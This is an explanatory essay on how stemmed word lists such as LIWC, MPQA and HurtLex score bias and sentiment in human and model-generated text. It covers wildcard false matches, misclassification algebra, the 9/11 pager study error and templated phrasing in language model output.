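# Stemmed Word Lists as Detectors of Bias in Generated Text: Wildcards, Overlapping Categories and False Positives

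## How a stemmed word list turns text into a bias score

A lexicon, or word list, is a fixed set of entries sorted into categories. Researchers score a text by counting how many of its words fall into each category. Psychologists built the best-known lexicons to study how people write about their feelings. More recently, researchers have applied the technique to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to find out whether a model writes differently about women and men, or about other groups. Lexicons for this purpose often have an "agentic" category for wording that presents a person as assertive and achieving, and a "communal" category for wording that presents them as warm and helpful. Many entries are stems, which match any word that begins with the same letters, so "confiden*" matches "confident" and "confidence" but also "confidential".

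The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still includes comparison with predefined word lists as a way to measure bias in generated text, and large studies rely on it. In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) had 16 models write bedtime stories for "my daughter" or "my son" and kept 62,873 of them. They counted 32.14 agency words per 1,000 tokens (roughly, words) in the stories for daughters and 34.88 in those for sons. Communion words were more common in the stories for daughters, at 49.33 per 1,000 tokens compared with 46.00 for sons.

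### From words to a percentage

The program splits a text into words and looks up each one. Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, illustrate this with the opening of an old novel, "It was a dark and stormy night". Their program, LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), reports the percentage of a text's words in each of its categories, and one word can count in several. LIWC finds "it" in its dictionary and adds one to the totals for function words, pronouns and impersonal pronouns. Then it finds "was" and adds one to the totals for verbs, auxiliary verbs and past-tense verbs.

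The LIWC dictionary contains word stems such as "hungr*", where the asterisk is a wildcard that accepts any letters, hyphens or numbers that follow. Any word that starts with those five letters, such as hungry, hungrier or hungriest, counts as an ingestion word. *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2015* (Pennebaker, Boyd and colleagues, 2015) also gives the standard example of a word that belongs to several categories. "Cried" adds to the count of five: sadness, negative emotion, overall affect, verbs and past focus. In the 1999 edition it added to four. Some categories contain others, so every sadness word is by definition also a negative emotion word. Other categories only share some words. "Celebrate", for example, belongs to both positive emotion and achievement, so a study that reports those two categories as separate findings may be counting the same word twice.

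The last step in scoring a single text is to divide the number of words counted in each category by the total number of words. LIWC's *How It Works* gives the example of a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words and 10 affiliation words, which scores 5.0% and 1.0%. Because one word can count in several categories, the percentages need not add up to 100. Percentages put long and short texts on the same scale, but a short text still provides little information, and LIWC advises some skepticism about anything under 25 to 50 words.

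To compare groups, researchers pool or average each group's scores and take a difference or a ratio. For the bedtime stories, 34.88 divided by 32.14 is 1.085, so agency words were 8.5% more frequent in the stories for sons. Muthukumarana and colleagues refined this procedure. For instance, they dropped negated words and did not count the words inside a matched phrase again within the same dictionary. They still counted a word in every dictionary that listed it. Some categories had very few matches. The career list produced 320 in the entire collection, and three of the models produced no career matches.

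### Where the method came from

The ancestor of these programs is the General Inquirer, which Philip Stone and colleagues developed at Harvard in 1961 for an IBM 7090 mainframe. It was in some respects more careful than later tools such as LIWC, which just tally categories. According to Rockwell and Sinclair's *The Beginnings of Content Analysis*, it could remove common endings from words, look up the remaining stems and then apply rules to separate the senses of common words. Even so, it became known as a "single-word-out-of-context" program, a label that Evans, in *Computer Environments for Content Analysis*, calls unkind but accurate. One of its dictionaries put "money" under "wealth", so the program treated any occurrence of the word as a sign of concern with wealth.

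In the 1980s, the psychologist James Pennebaker found that people who wrote about emotional upheavals later showed improvements in health, and he wanted to know which features of their essays went with the improvement. He asked judges to rate the essays, but they disagreed on most dimensions even after thorough training. The work was also slow and expensive, and it depressed the judges. So Pennebaker and Martha Francis wrote LIWC, a program that counts words, and judges chose the words for it between 1992 and 1994. Pennebaker and Francis (1999), in *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC)*, put the dictionary at 2,290 words and stems; the 2015 edition had almost 6,400.

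Pennebaker, Chung and colleagues report in *The Development and Psychometric Properties of LIWC2007* that by 2007 processing a page took a fraction of a second. The same text always gets the same score, and anyone with the list can find out which words produced it. Finding those words requires the list the program actually used, which may differ from the documented one. The bias detector *MABPD* (2026) comes with a documented lexicon of 449 distinct terms, but at startup the program merges them into a second dictionary of 560 terms in its own code. Since 218 terms appear in both, it matches text against 791.

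The method relies on human judgment when the word list is built. For LIWC2015, groups of four to eight judges rated how well each word fitted each category, and a word stayed only if a majority supported it. Because the judges rated words on a list, they could agree completely that "mad" belongs in the anger category and still not know how often "mad" means angry in a given batch of text.

### Exact, prefix and substring matching

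A program needs a rule for deciding when a word in the text matches an entry. Under exact matching, the entry must equal the whole word. Under prefix matching, which the asterisk indicates, the word must begin with the entry. Under substring matching, the entry can appear anywhere in the word.

The choice of matching rule matters most for short entries. If a list of male words includes "he", exact matching finds only "he". Prefix matching also finds "help", "heaven" and "her". Substring matching adds "the", "mother" and "she", so every female pronoun would also raise the count of male pronouns. Few people would choose substring matching deliberately, but a programmer gets it by using the simplest available test, which checks whether one string of letters contains another.

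Prefix matching can also count unrelated words, as Pennebaker and Francis acknowledged from the start. When they explained the asterisk to LIWC users who wanted to build their own categories, they noted that "plum*" counts plumbing and plump as well as plum and plums.

Wildcards are easily confused with stemming and lemmatisation, two other techniques for handling word endings. Whoever writes the list chooses which entries get a wildcard, and the text itself stays unchanged. A stemming algorithm strips endings from every word in the text by general rules, much as the General Inquirer could. Lemmatisation replaces each inflected form with its dictionary form, so that "cried" becomes "cry". In *Automated dictionary-based approaches*, a set of lecture slides, Benoit (2011) rates lemmatisation as more powerful than stemming. The same slides include "compet*" in a list of economic terms. Lemmatisation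 would reduce "competes" and "competed" to "compete" but leave "competition" as a separate noun, which the list's author would have to add by hand. The wildcard entry matches all of these words, as well as "competent".

### What a match has to mean

A count of matches supports a conclusion about bias only if three conditions hold, and a list can meet any one of them without meeting the others. The entries must match the words their author intended. Those words must carry the intended meaning in the sentences where they occur. The category total must measure bias rather than something else, such as subject matter.

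Unintended words are the easiest failure to catch, because anyone who reads through a list of the matched words will see them. For example, "plumbing" stands out in a list of fruit. Some errors come from preparing the text rather than from the word list. Pennebaker and Francis warned that removing the periods turns "U.S." into the pronoun "us" and "a.m." into the verb "am".

Meaning in context is a harder problem, because the matched word itself looks correct. LIWC counts "mad" as anger even in "I'm mad about him" and "mad as a hatter". Tausczik and Pennebaker concede that such programs ignore context, irony, sarcasm and idioms. LIWC's developers argue that the error matters little in a long text, because a happy writer who uses "mad" once will generally use several positive words and few other angry ones. That is reasonable for one person writing freely about a mood, but less reassuring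 for a chatbot that produces the same stock phrase in thousands of letters, because the mistake recurs in each one.

In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) counted words in interviews with four public commentators, among them the investor Ray Dalio. Dalio's negative words and words of certainty rose and fell together from month to month, with a correlation of 0.851. When a language model classified whole sentences instead, the correlation fell to 0.206. One source of the difference was the phrase "never absolutely totally confident", which the word count scored as high certainty because "never" and "absolutely" were both on the certainty list.

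The example is sound, but I would not put the whole drop down to context.

As printed, Chen's formula divides a month's matches from all interviews by the average length of one interview. A month with five interviews therefore scores about five times as high, in every category, as a month with one. That alone would make negative words and certainty words move together, and would also explain why hedging words tracked negative words just as closely (0.868). The model's classification used shares of sentences, which do not have this problem. Dividing by average interview length may have caused some, perhaps much, of the collapse.

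A word can match a list in its intended sense and still not be evidence of bias. *Ready to Translate, Not to Represent?* (2025) prints the keyword lists it used to help detect bias in model output. The gender list includes "he" and "doctor", the cultural list includes "rice" and "tea", and the racial list includes "white". A sentence about drinking tea matches the cultural list but is no evidence of bias. The fairness audit *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) measures negative tone with 15 terms, including "cannot" and "risk", which an honest answer about a dangerous drug would likely contain. These are problems of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the property it is named after.

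Muthukumarana and colleagues used matched comparisons, varying only the child's gender within each combination of model, country and narrator, so a real difference in vocabulary must come from that change. The difference may not amount to stereotyping, because their counts cover every character in a story, and a bold grandmother in a boy's story raises the agency score for sons. They therefore describe the results as shifts in narrative language. Three reviewers also read 50 pairs of stories, and how well their judgments agreed with the word counts varied by dimension.

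The early evidence for LIWC was similarly mixed. Pennebaker and Francis report an experiment in which 72 students wrote either about their deepest feelings on coming to college or, unemotionally, about an object or event. Across all the essays, LIWC's score for negative emotion correlated at 0.75 with judges' ratings, but within each of the two conditions the average correlation was 0.38. Much of the higher figure came from telling emotional essays apart from deliberately flat ones, which is far easier than ranking essays of the same kind, as studies of bias usually have to do.

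### How errors shrink a difference, or invent one

Suppose a list flags a text as agentic whenever it finds an agentic word, and suppose careful readers have settled which texts really are agentic. Three quantities then describe the list's errors:

- Recall, or sensitivity, is the share of truly agentic texts that the list flags.
- Specificity is the share of the other texts that it correctly leaves unflagged.
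- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged texts that really are agentic.

Epidemiologists have long worked with the same quantities, because a blood test can err in the same two directions as a word list. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the rate that an imperfect test will report. Call the true rate p, recall Se and specificity Sp. The truly agentic texts make up a share p of the total, and the list flags a fraction Se of them. The rest make up 1 − p, and the list wrongly flags a fraction 1 − Sp of those. The measured rate m is the sum:

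m = Se·p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Precision is the correct part of that sum divided by the whole, Se·p / m, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* sets out. It therefore depends on how common the property is, as well as on the list. When few texts are agentic, false alarms can outnumber correct matches even if the false alarm rate is low.

Now compare two groups with true rates p₁ and p₂. If recall and specificity are the same in both, subtracting one measured rate from the other leaves

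m₁ − m₂ = (Se + Sp − 1)(p₁ − p₂)

If a list does better than chance but makes some errors, the factor in the first bracket lies between 0 and 1, so equal error rates shrink a real difference. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies* works through a medical case with true rates of 10% and 5%, recall of 90% and specificity of 95%. The measured rates are 13.5% and 9.25%, so the gap falls from 5 points to 4.25 and the ratio from 2 to 1.46.

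Measurement error can do more than make a study cautious, despite the belief this result has encouraged. This happens when the error rates differ between the groups, which statisticians call differential error. Suppose both groups have a true rate of 10% and recall is 80% in both, but specificity is 95% in group A and 90% in group B.

| Per 1,000 texts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly agentic | 100 | 100 |
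| Correctly flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 | 90 |
| All flagged | 125 (12.5%) | 170 (17%) |
| Precision | 64% | 47% |

Although the groups are identical, a study would report that agentic language is over a third more common in group B. Collecting more text would only narrow the margin of error around this false gap. Ordinary differences in subject matter can make specificity differ between groups. If "care" is on a communal list and the texts about one group mention intensive care units more often, that group will have more false matches.

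TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, found differential error in Perspective, a machine-learning classifier for toxic comments that is much more sophisticated than a word list. They compared its labels with human labels on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it disproportionately mislabelled comments as toxic when they disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. In a regression on Perspective's labels, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, but this relationship disappeared with the human labels. The researchers note that their argument extends to dictionaries, and warn that such systematic errors can push a result in any direction.

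The same algebra applies when the unit is a word instead of a text, but the differences are then very small. The gap in agency words between stories for sons and stories for daughters was 2.74 per 1,000 tokens, or about one extra match in every two or three stories of 150 words. False matches could in principle account for that gap. All 15 models with enough usable stories leaned the same way in their balance of agency to communion words, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This agreement is weaker evidence against an error in the dictionaries, because the same dictionaries scored every model.

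Anyone who knows the error rates can run the formula backwards. Solving it for the true rate gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (m + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The corrected rate is 0.075 / 0.75 for group A in the table and 0.07 / 0.70 for group B. Both equal 10%, so the false difference disappears. But Edwards and colleagues stress that when error rates differ between groups, the correction needs separate estimates for each. If a researcher instead checks a mixed sample, finds an average specificity of 92.5% and applies it to both groups, the corrected rates are 6.9% and 13.1%, and the false gap grows from 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

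## Computer messages counted as anger: the pager study of 11 September 2001

A false difference of this kind appeared in a 2010 study of how Americans reacted to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The psychologists Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff reported that anger rose steadily through the day. Much of the rise came from one computer system, which sent almost the same request for a reboot thousands of times. The study compared hours of the day, and the word list produced more errors in the later hours.

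### The original finding

In November 2009 WikiLeaks published an archive of messages sent on the day of the attacks to pagers, pocket devices that displayed short texts. According to Mainz University's *Sadness, fear, anger* (2010), the archive held 573,000 records and 6.4 million words from more than 85,000 pagers. Back, Küfner and Egloff studied 18 hours of it, beginning two hours before the first plane struck. Time's *Charting the Emotions of 9/11* reports that they removed technical codes and addresses, which left about 29% of the material. They used LIWC to count words for sadness, anxiety and anger in five-minute blocks.

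Sadness changed little. Anxiety jumped at particular moments, such as the fall of the South Tower, and soon dropped back. Anger words rose from about 0.25% of the text at 8:45 a.m. to nearly 2.5% by the end. The researchers concluded that anger "accumulated over the course of the day", and Küfner linked it to a desire for revenge.

Psychologists who commented in Miller-McCune's *An Emotional Timeline of Sept. 11, 2001* advised against reading too much into the result, because pager users might be unusual and grieving people might send fewer messages. These doubts were sensible, but they assumed that people had sent the messages.

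### One pager and 5,974 requests for a reboot

Cynthia Pury, a psychologist who studies courage, downloaded the same archive to look for signs of courage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *On 9/11, Americans may not have been as angry as you thought*, she found the error after opening the messages in Excel, which displays them line by line, whereas LIWC reports only totals.

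In *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, Pury (2011) searched 280,074 text messages for every word on LIWC's anger list and found 16,624 matches. Of these, 5,974 (35.9%) came from nearly identical messages to a single pager, which she calls Pager X. Each message was a request to reboot a named machine in a named cabinet and contained the word "CRITICAL". LIWC lists "critical" as an anger word, presumably because critical people find fault, but in a server alert it means urgent.

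The first of these messages went out at 11:42 a.m. Their number climbed quickly and levelled off by 3:30 p.m. at about 46 every five minutes. The apparent anger kept rising after that because the total number of messages was falling, so the false matches made up a growing share of them. By the last five minutes of the period, about one text message in six was a request for a reboot.

The attempt to clean the data probably made the error worse. To get rid of technical codes, Back and his co-authors counted only words that LIWC recognised. That removed most of the machine names and codes from each reboot message but kept "critical", which then made up a large share of the few words left.

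### What remained after the correction

When Pury removed the Pager X messages, the correlation between time of day and anger words per message fell from 0.84 to 0.20. The rate still roughly doubled after the first attack, from 0.019 anger words per message to 0.039, but it then stayed at about the same level. In the hours after the attack, its correlation with time was only 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

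The original team, Back, Küfner and Egloff, conceded the error four days after Pury's letter appeared. Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed* quotes from their reply, *Automatic or the people?* (2011). They had not expected automatic messages to count as anger and also "show a non-random time course". They said that their results for sadness and anxiety still stood, and that Pury's own analysis showed a strong increase in anger after the first attack.

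One pager generated 36% of the anger words, and measured anger still doubled after its messages were removed. Some later accounts overstate the pager's effect. The textbook *Bit by Bit*, in its section *2.3.9 Dirty*, states that this pager generated most of the apparently angry messages and that removing them "completely eliminates" the apparent increase in anger.

That doubling is still only a word count. Pury removed one repeated message, and the remaining 10,650 matches may include other false ones. The teaching handout *Emotions in pagers after 9/11* suggests that the reboot messages probably came from systems affected by damage from the attacks. This is a guess, but if the attacks disrupted other computers too, some of the remaining increase could also come from computer messages.

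### Why more text does not help

The word list counted "critical" as anger, but the word means something different in a server alert than in a quarrel. This alone would have been a small problem, because a few people write about a critical meeting on any day, and there is little reason for their number to grow hour by hour. Here, though, repetition turned one misreading into 5,974 matches.

It is tempting to expect such mistakes to average out in a large enough collection. Chance variation does average out, because unusually high and unusually low counts tend to cancel. A false match only ever adds to the count. Suppose a share t of texts contains a template, meaning a stock passage that recurs with little change, and that each copy produces k false matches. A collection of N texts then contains N·t·k false matches, and dividing by N gives

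false matches per text = t·k

The error in the average does not depend on the size of the collection, because ten times as much text from the same source brings ten times as many copies of the template. An ordinary significance test will also mislead if it treats the 5,974 matches as independent evidence, because they all result from one decision about how to word the alert.

Text from other sources can help because it lowers t. Thousands more pagers without such alerts would have diluted the effect of Pager X. But TeBlunthuis and colleagues point out that any remaining error, even if random, can still exaggerate a relationship in a regression with several variables.

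### Stock phrases in the output of language models

A study of one language model resembles a study of one very busy pager. However many letters or stories the researchers request, they all come from the same source, with the same habits of wording. Several comparisons with human writing show how strong these habits are:

- In *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), the phrase "testament to" occurs 222 times per million words in English text from models and 7 times in the matching human collection.
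- Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, compared two collections of eight million words each. "One of the most" appeared 2,787 times in the model text and 870 times in the human text.
- *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that a typical model's favourite opening phrase begins 2.7–4.4% of its stories. For the most repetitive model the figure was 22%.

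Models also repeat structures. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had asked for emotional support online. A single pattern of steps, such as paraphrasing the problem, validating the feeling and giving advice, fitted 83–90% of model replies in one sample and 60–83% in a second. Human replies were more varied. The study's models date from 2024 and 2025, while the figures for story openings are from late 2026.

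Whether a template distorts a comparison between groups depends on how often it occurs in each. If r is a group's rate of correct matches, its measured rate is r + k·t, and the difference between two groups is

m₁ − m₂ = (r₁ − r₂) + k(t₁ − t₂)

When the template is equally common in both groups, the last term is zero, so the measured level is too high but the difference between the groups is correct. When the template's frequency differs between the groups, it adds its own difference to the result, which is the differential error described earlier.

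Suppose a model writes recommendation letters for two groups of people, and many of the letters praise the candidate's "critical thinking". LIWC's anger list would count each use of that phrase as anger.

| Anger matches per 100 letters | Group A | Group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches only | 30 | 20 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Phrase in 40 letters of each group | 70 | 60 | 10 | 1.17 |
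| Phrase in 40 letters for A, 60 for B | 70 | 80 | −10 | 0.88 |

In the second row, the template doesn't change the difference but moves the ratio closer to 1, so a study that reports ratios would understate the gap. In the third row, it reverses the result. A study that only records whether a letter contains any match is even more easily distorted, because a template that appeared in every letter would make them all count as matches and hide any difference.

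The frequencies are probably unequal. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) gave the same prompts to several models and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 opened 46% of its texts with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The rates also depended on the topic. Wording that a model repeats from the prompt can also differ between groups, because the prompts differ.

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is the closest parallel to the pager study. The researchers asked three small models about Americans and North Koreans, many of them with a mental health condition. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 refused to answer 43 times out of 60 for North Koreans and 20 times out of 60 for Americans. In the other set, the counts were 58 and 33. The researchers then scored all the responses with HurtLex, a lexicon of hateful words.

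Their program split "I can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is a HurtLex entry, so every refusal matched. Refusals are also short, so a single match had a large weight, as in the reboot messages. Without the refusals, responses about North Koreans had lower HurtLex scores than those about Americans, with ratios of 0.79 and 0.92 in the two sets. With the refusals included, the ratios rose to 1.18 and 1.50. Deleting the entry "can" lowered them to 0.77 and 0.97.

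The model did refuse unequally, and that may well matter more than the wording of its answers. But HurtLex detected the refusals by accident, and someone who saw only its scores would have concluded that the model used more hateful language about North Koreans. Other stock phrases were more common in answers about Americans. In the first set, 28 of 160 answers about Americans opened with a reminder that the writer was an AI, compared with 8 of 137 about North Koreans.

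Templates are fairly easy to find by reading individual texts. Pury recommends reading samples of each matched word in context and watching for false matches that repeat. Software that deletes exact duplicates would have missed the reboot messages, because the date and time kept changing. Sorting the matches by the few words on either side would have brought "CRITICAL" to the top.

When a template causes a false match, it is safer to discount the match and keep the text. Deleting every refusal would have hidden the unequal treatment that Kashif and colleagues found. Repeating a stock phrase can also be a form of bias itself, as when a model calls every woman "warm and caring".

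### When a liability is not bad news

A word can also have the wrong sense across a whole field of writing, so that the errors don't come from any single message. In *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, Loughran and McDonald (2011) tested a general list of negative words on 50,115 annual reports by American companies. The list came from the General Inquirer's Harvard dictionary, and finance researchers often used it to measure how pessimistic a text was.

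Loughran and McDonald estimated that 73.8% of the list's matches were words that are not typically negative in a financial report. "Tax", "costs" and "capital" were among the most frequent. "Liability" is an ordinary accounting term, "board" usually refers to the directors, and "vice" is usually part of "vice-president". To get this figure, they examined the words that occurred in at least 5% of the reports, judged how each was most likely used, and drew up their own list of 2,337 negative words. The estimate is therefore based on their judgement of each word, not on a reading of each sentence.

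They drew the same distinction as between equal and unequal templates. Every company has taxes and costs, so these words mostly add noise. "Mine" is different because it was the most common "negative" word in the reports of coal and precious-metal companies. In the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, it accounted for over a quarter of all negative matches. A study that compared industries with the Harvard list would therefore rate mining companies as more negative because their reports mention mines. Among drug companies, "cancer" was the tenth most common negative word.

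Loughran and McDonald looked at share prices in the days after each report came out. Companies whose reports had more of the Harvard words did no worse than others, while those with more words from the new list did. The relationship was weak, with a correlation of −0.021. The Harvard list also performed about as well as the new one when they gave less weight to words that occur in most reports. This weighting reduces the effect of common words like "tax". It would have reduced the effect of the reboot message much less, because that message made up only about 2% of the pager messages.

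They also left out the reports' exhibits, which contain a lot of template language. One standard certificate, signed by the chief executive, includes the words "untrue", "omit", "weaknesses" and "fraud" whether or not the company is honest. Their main conclusions stayed the same when they included the exhibits.

Even a list made for one field can match a word used in a sense the list wasn't meant to count. "Critical" is on Loughran and McDonald's own negative list and was the eleventh most frequent match in the section where managers discuss the year's results. Since the early 2000s, that section has usually included a passage on "critical accounting policies", where the word means "important".

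## What a wildcard matches by accident: sentiment lexicons compared

Loughran and McDonald put "critical" on their list deliberately, but a wildcard also counts words that nobody meant to include. This is easiest to see in sentiment lexicons, which mark words as positive or negative, because several groups have built one and their scores for the same word should agree.

Reagan (2017), in *Towards a Science of Human Stories*, compared six of these lexicons word by word, and published much of the work with four colleagues as *Sentiment analysis methods for understanding large-scale texts* (2017). Four of the six matter most here:

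- LIWC. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Reply to Garcia et al*, counted 907 entries for positive or negative emotion in its 2007 edition, 596 of them stems.
- MPQA (the Multi-Perspective Question Answering Subjectivity Dictionary), which also uses stems.
- Bing Liu's Opinion Lexicon, which lists only whole words.
- labMT, which has 10,222 whole words and no stems. Each word has a happiness score from 1 to 9, the average of 50 people's ratings.

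### Opposite scores for the same word

Reagan's program first looked for a word among a lexicon's whole-word entries and tried the stems only if it found no match. To find conflicts, Reagan ran the entries of one lexicon over the words in another and listed those with opposite signs. LIWC's entries scored 22 of MPQA's negative words as positive and 19 of its positive words as negative. With Liu's lexicon, the figures were 19 and 34.

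These conflicts are few, and Reagan found that the lexicons agreed well overall. But some are strange, such as LIWC's scoring of "dearth", "cheerless", "faithless", "laughingstock" and "grating" as positive.

Reagan lists these words without the LIWC entries that matched them. Some of the entries appear elsewhere in the thesis or in *Choosing the Right Words* (Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues, 2013), which tested the same edition of LIWC. The entries marked "probably" in the table are inferences from the spelling.

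| Word | LIWC's score | Entry that matched | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| laughingstock | positive | laugh* | The compound means a target of mockery |
| friendless | positive | friend* | "-less" reverses the meaning |
| cheerless | positive | probably cheer* | "-less" reverses the meaning |
| faithless | positive | probably faith* | "-less" reverses the meaning |
| dearth | positive | probably dear* | Different word |
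| grating | positive | probably grati*, for "gratitude" | Different word |
| number | negative | numb* | Different word |
| Richard | positive | rich* | A name |

The suffix "-less" causes errors in both directions. LIWC scored "guiltless", "blameless" and "faultless" as negative, along with "risk-free" and "trouble-free", because its wildcard also matches hyphens. MPQA scored "hopeless", "helpless" and "careless" as positive and "fearless" as negative. LIWC got those four right because it has separate entries for them. Its developers evidently dealt with the common cases but missed "cheerless".

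Other conflicts don't come from wildcards. LIWC lists "challenge" as positive and MPQA lists it as negative, and both entries match the intended word. A challenge can be an opportunity or a burden, so neither score is a mistake. "Silly" and "flirt" are similar. Human ratings of "silly" also differ. labMT's online raters gave it 5.30 out of 9, while students in Florida had given it 7.41 in an earlier survey. Some conflicts come from errors in the other lexicon, such as MPQA's listing of "terrified" as positive.

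Only five of the 22 words that LIWC scored as positive and MPQA as negative clearly matched a wildcard stem by accident. About half of the 19 words that LIWC scored as negative and MPQA as positive were clearly accidental matches, including "exhaustive", which LIWC presumably counted as a form of "exhausted".

### Bad entries and bad counts

To see how much odd words distort a lexicon's results, Reagan and colleagues ranked the 24 sections of the New York Times from 1987 to 2008 by happiness. The Society section came first with both LIWC and labMT, which makes sense because it is full of weddings and graduations, but it came 18th with MPQA.

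The negative entry "mar*", presumably meant for the verb "to mar", contributed most to MPQA's result. It matched 1,211 different words, most often "married" (36,750 times), "marriage" (5,977), "marketing" (5,382), "Mary" (4,403) and "mark" (2,624).

Suppose entry i produces nᵢ matches and a share eᵢ of them are wrong. The share of wrong matches in the whole count is then

Σ nᵢeᵢ / Σ nᵢ

so each entry's errors count in proportion to how often it matches. If 99 reliable entries match 10 times each, and one bad entry matches 990 times, 1% of the entries are bad but half of the matches are. Short stems make this likely, because an emotional word such as "numb" or "mar" is fairly rare, while its accidental neighbours, "number" and "married", are everyday words. Conversely, "dearth" and "cheerless" look terrible on a list but hardly ever occur.

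Stems may cause only a small share of the errors in ordinary text. Schwartz and colleagues had three judges assess 1,000 matches of LIWC's emotion words in Facebook posts, and 70.4% were correct. When they classified about 100 of the wrong ones, 38 were the right word in the wrong sense and only 5 came from a stem. At that rate, stems would cause one or two errors in every hundred matches, but they could cause many more in a text whose subject happens to match a stem.

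The stem "mar*" only partly explained MPQA's ranking. After the researchers removed it and four other entries, the Society section rose only to 15th. The section had ranked 11th under Liu's lexicon, which has no stems, largely because that lexicon lists "miss" and "vice" as negative. Without those two words, the section ranked second.

The researchers had no independent ratings of the newspaper's mood, so they judged each lexicon by the words behind its score and by its agreement with the others. That makes it easy to overlook errors that produce the expected answer. In LIWC's result for the Society section, they questioned "miss" and "trust" but not the top contributor, "rich*". That wildcard also counts every Richard and Richardson as positive, and wedding notices are full of names, so LIWC may have reached the plausible answer partly by accident.

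### What the repairs cost

The most direct fix is to replace the stem with a list of inflected forms. A list of "mar", "mars", "marred" and "marring" excludes "married", though it still matches the planet Mars. It also misses misspellings, new words and any form its author forgets. Schwartz and colleagues automated the step by replacing each LIWC stem with all the matching words that occurred at least 20 times in a million tweets. This drops the rarer forms and keeps false matches such as "number", but someone can now see them on the list and delete them. labMT uses no stems, but building it took more than half a million individual ratings, and it has no score for any word outside its 10,222.

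Lemmatising the text first keeps "marriage" apart from "mar" and "cheerless" apart from "cheer", but the list's author has to add related words by hand. The software also has to work out the part of speech, since "number" is usually a noun but is also the comparative of "numb". The text and the list must also be in the same form. Dodds and colleagues mention a lexicon of mostly dictionary forms, which includes "sing" but not "sang" or "sung", so it would miss those two forms in unlemmatised text.

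Longer stems are less work. LIWC's "gratef*" matches "grateful" and "gratefully" but not "grating". But it also misses "gratitude", and adding "grati*" to match that word matches "grating" too. Sometimes no stem length works, because any stem that matches both "numbed" and "numbness" also matches "number".

An exception list keeps the stem but excludes specific words from the count. It keeps the main advantage of a wildcard, which is finding forms the author never thought of, but it still counts accidental matches that nobody has noticed yet. The exceptions also depend on the material. Newspaper text requires exceptions for "married" and "Mary", while a collection of recommendation letters might require "confidential" as an exception to "confiden*".

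The most drastic option is to delete doubtful entries altogether, and Schwartz and colleagues measured the effect. They estimated how often each word appears as its most common part of speech and in its most common sense, then removed the words that were too ambiguous. Precision rose from 70.4% to 77.3%, but the number of matches fell from 1,000 to 471. The deletions removed about 340 correct matches and about 190 wrong ones. They consider this trade-off reasonable with millions of posts to draw on, but it would be much worse with a few hundred letters. A stricter cutoff left only 237 matches, and precision fell back to 75.5%.

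### Word shift graphs

To choose among these repairs, a researcher has to know which entries are affecting the result. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (Gallagher, Frank and colleagues, 2020) describes a bar chart that shows this for any comparison of two texts.

Let φ be a word's score in the lexicon, and let p₁ and p₂ be its share of the scored words in the first and second text. A text's overall score is the average of its words' scores, so the difference between the two texts is a sum with one term for each word:

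contribution of a word = (p₂ − p₁)(φ − φ_ref)

The reference score φ_ref is usually the neutral point of the scale, which is 5 for labMT. It cancels out of the total, because the shares add up to 1 in both texts, but it gives each word's contribution a sensible sign. If a word with a score of 2 rises from 0.1% of the first text to 0.2% of the second, it contributes 0.001 × (2 − 5) = −0.003, which makes the second text look less happy. A positive word that becomes rarer also makes the second text look less happy.

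The graph ranks words by the size of their contribution. Words with bars to the right raise the second text's score, and those with bars to the left lower it. Colour shows whether the word is positive or negative, and shading shows whether it became more or less frequent.

Gallagher and colleagues used labMT to compare the two halves of *Moby Dick*, and the second half scored 0.09 lower for happiness. The words "cried", "cry" and "coffin" contributed a lot to the difference. In the novel, however, "cried" mostly means "said", and about a third of the uses of "coffin" are the surname Coffin. The difference fell to 0.07 when the researchers removed all three words, and to 0.08 when they removed "cried", "cry" and only the capitalised "Coffin".

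The graph shows which words are suspicious, but somebody still has to decide what to do about them. In another example, tweets from city parks looked happier than tweets from elsewhere, partly because labMT gives high scores to "park", "beach" and "zoo". These words may only reflect where the person is, though Gallagher and colleagues accept that there are arguments for keeping them.

With a stemmed lexicon, the graph also needs to show the individual words that each stem matches. Reagan's graph for the Society section has a single bar for "mar*", and the problem became obvious only after the matching words were listed.

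### Showing the words, and when errors cancel

Dodds and colleagues argue that anyone who reports a word-based score should show which words produced it, both to check that the measure works as intended and to learn about the text. They made this argument in a dispute over labMT, whose critics had suggested that its survey made people rate words too positively. The critics' evidence was that LIWC's function words, which they expected to be neutral, received a wide range of scores. Dodds and colleagues replied that LIWC's function words include "greatest" and "worst", which is clear from reading the list. They advise readers to question studies that don't show the words, and Reagan and colleagues call such work "indefensible".

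This comparison comes largely from the people who developed labMT and word shift graphs. They built labMT partly from New York Times text, which gave it an advantage in the newspaper test. But the argument doesn't depend on labMT being the best lexicon.

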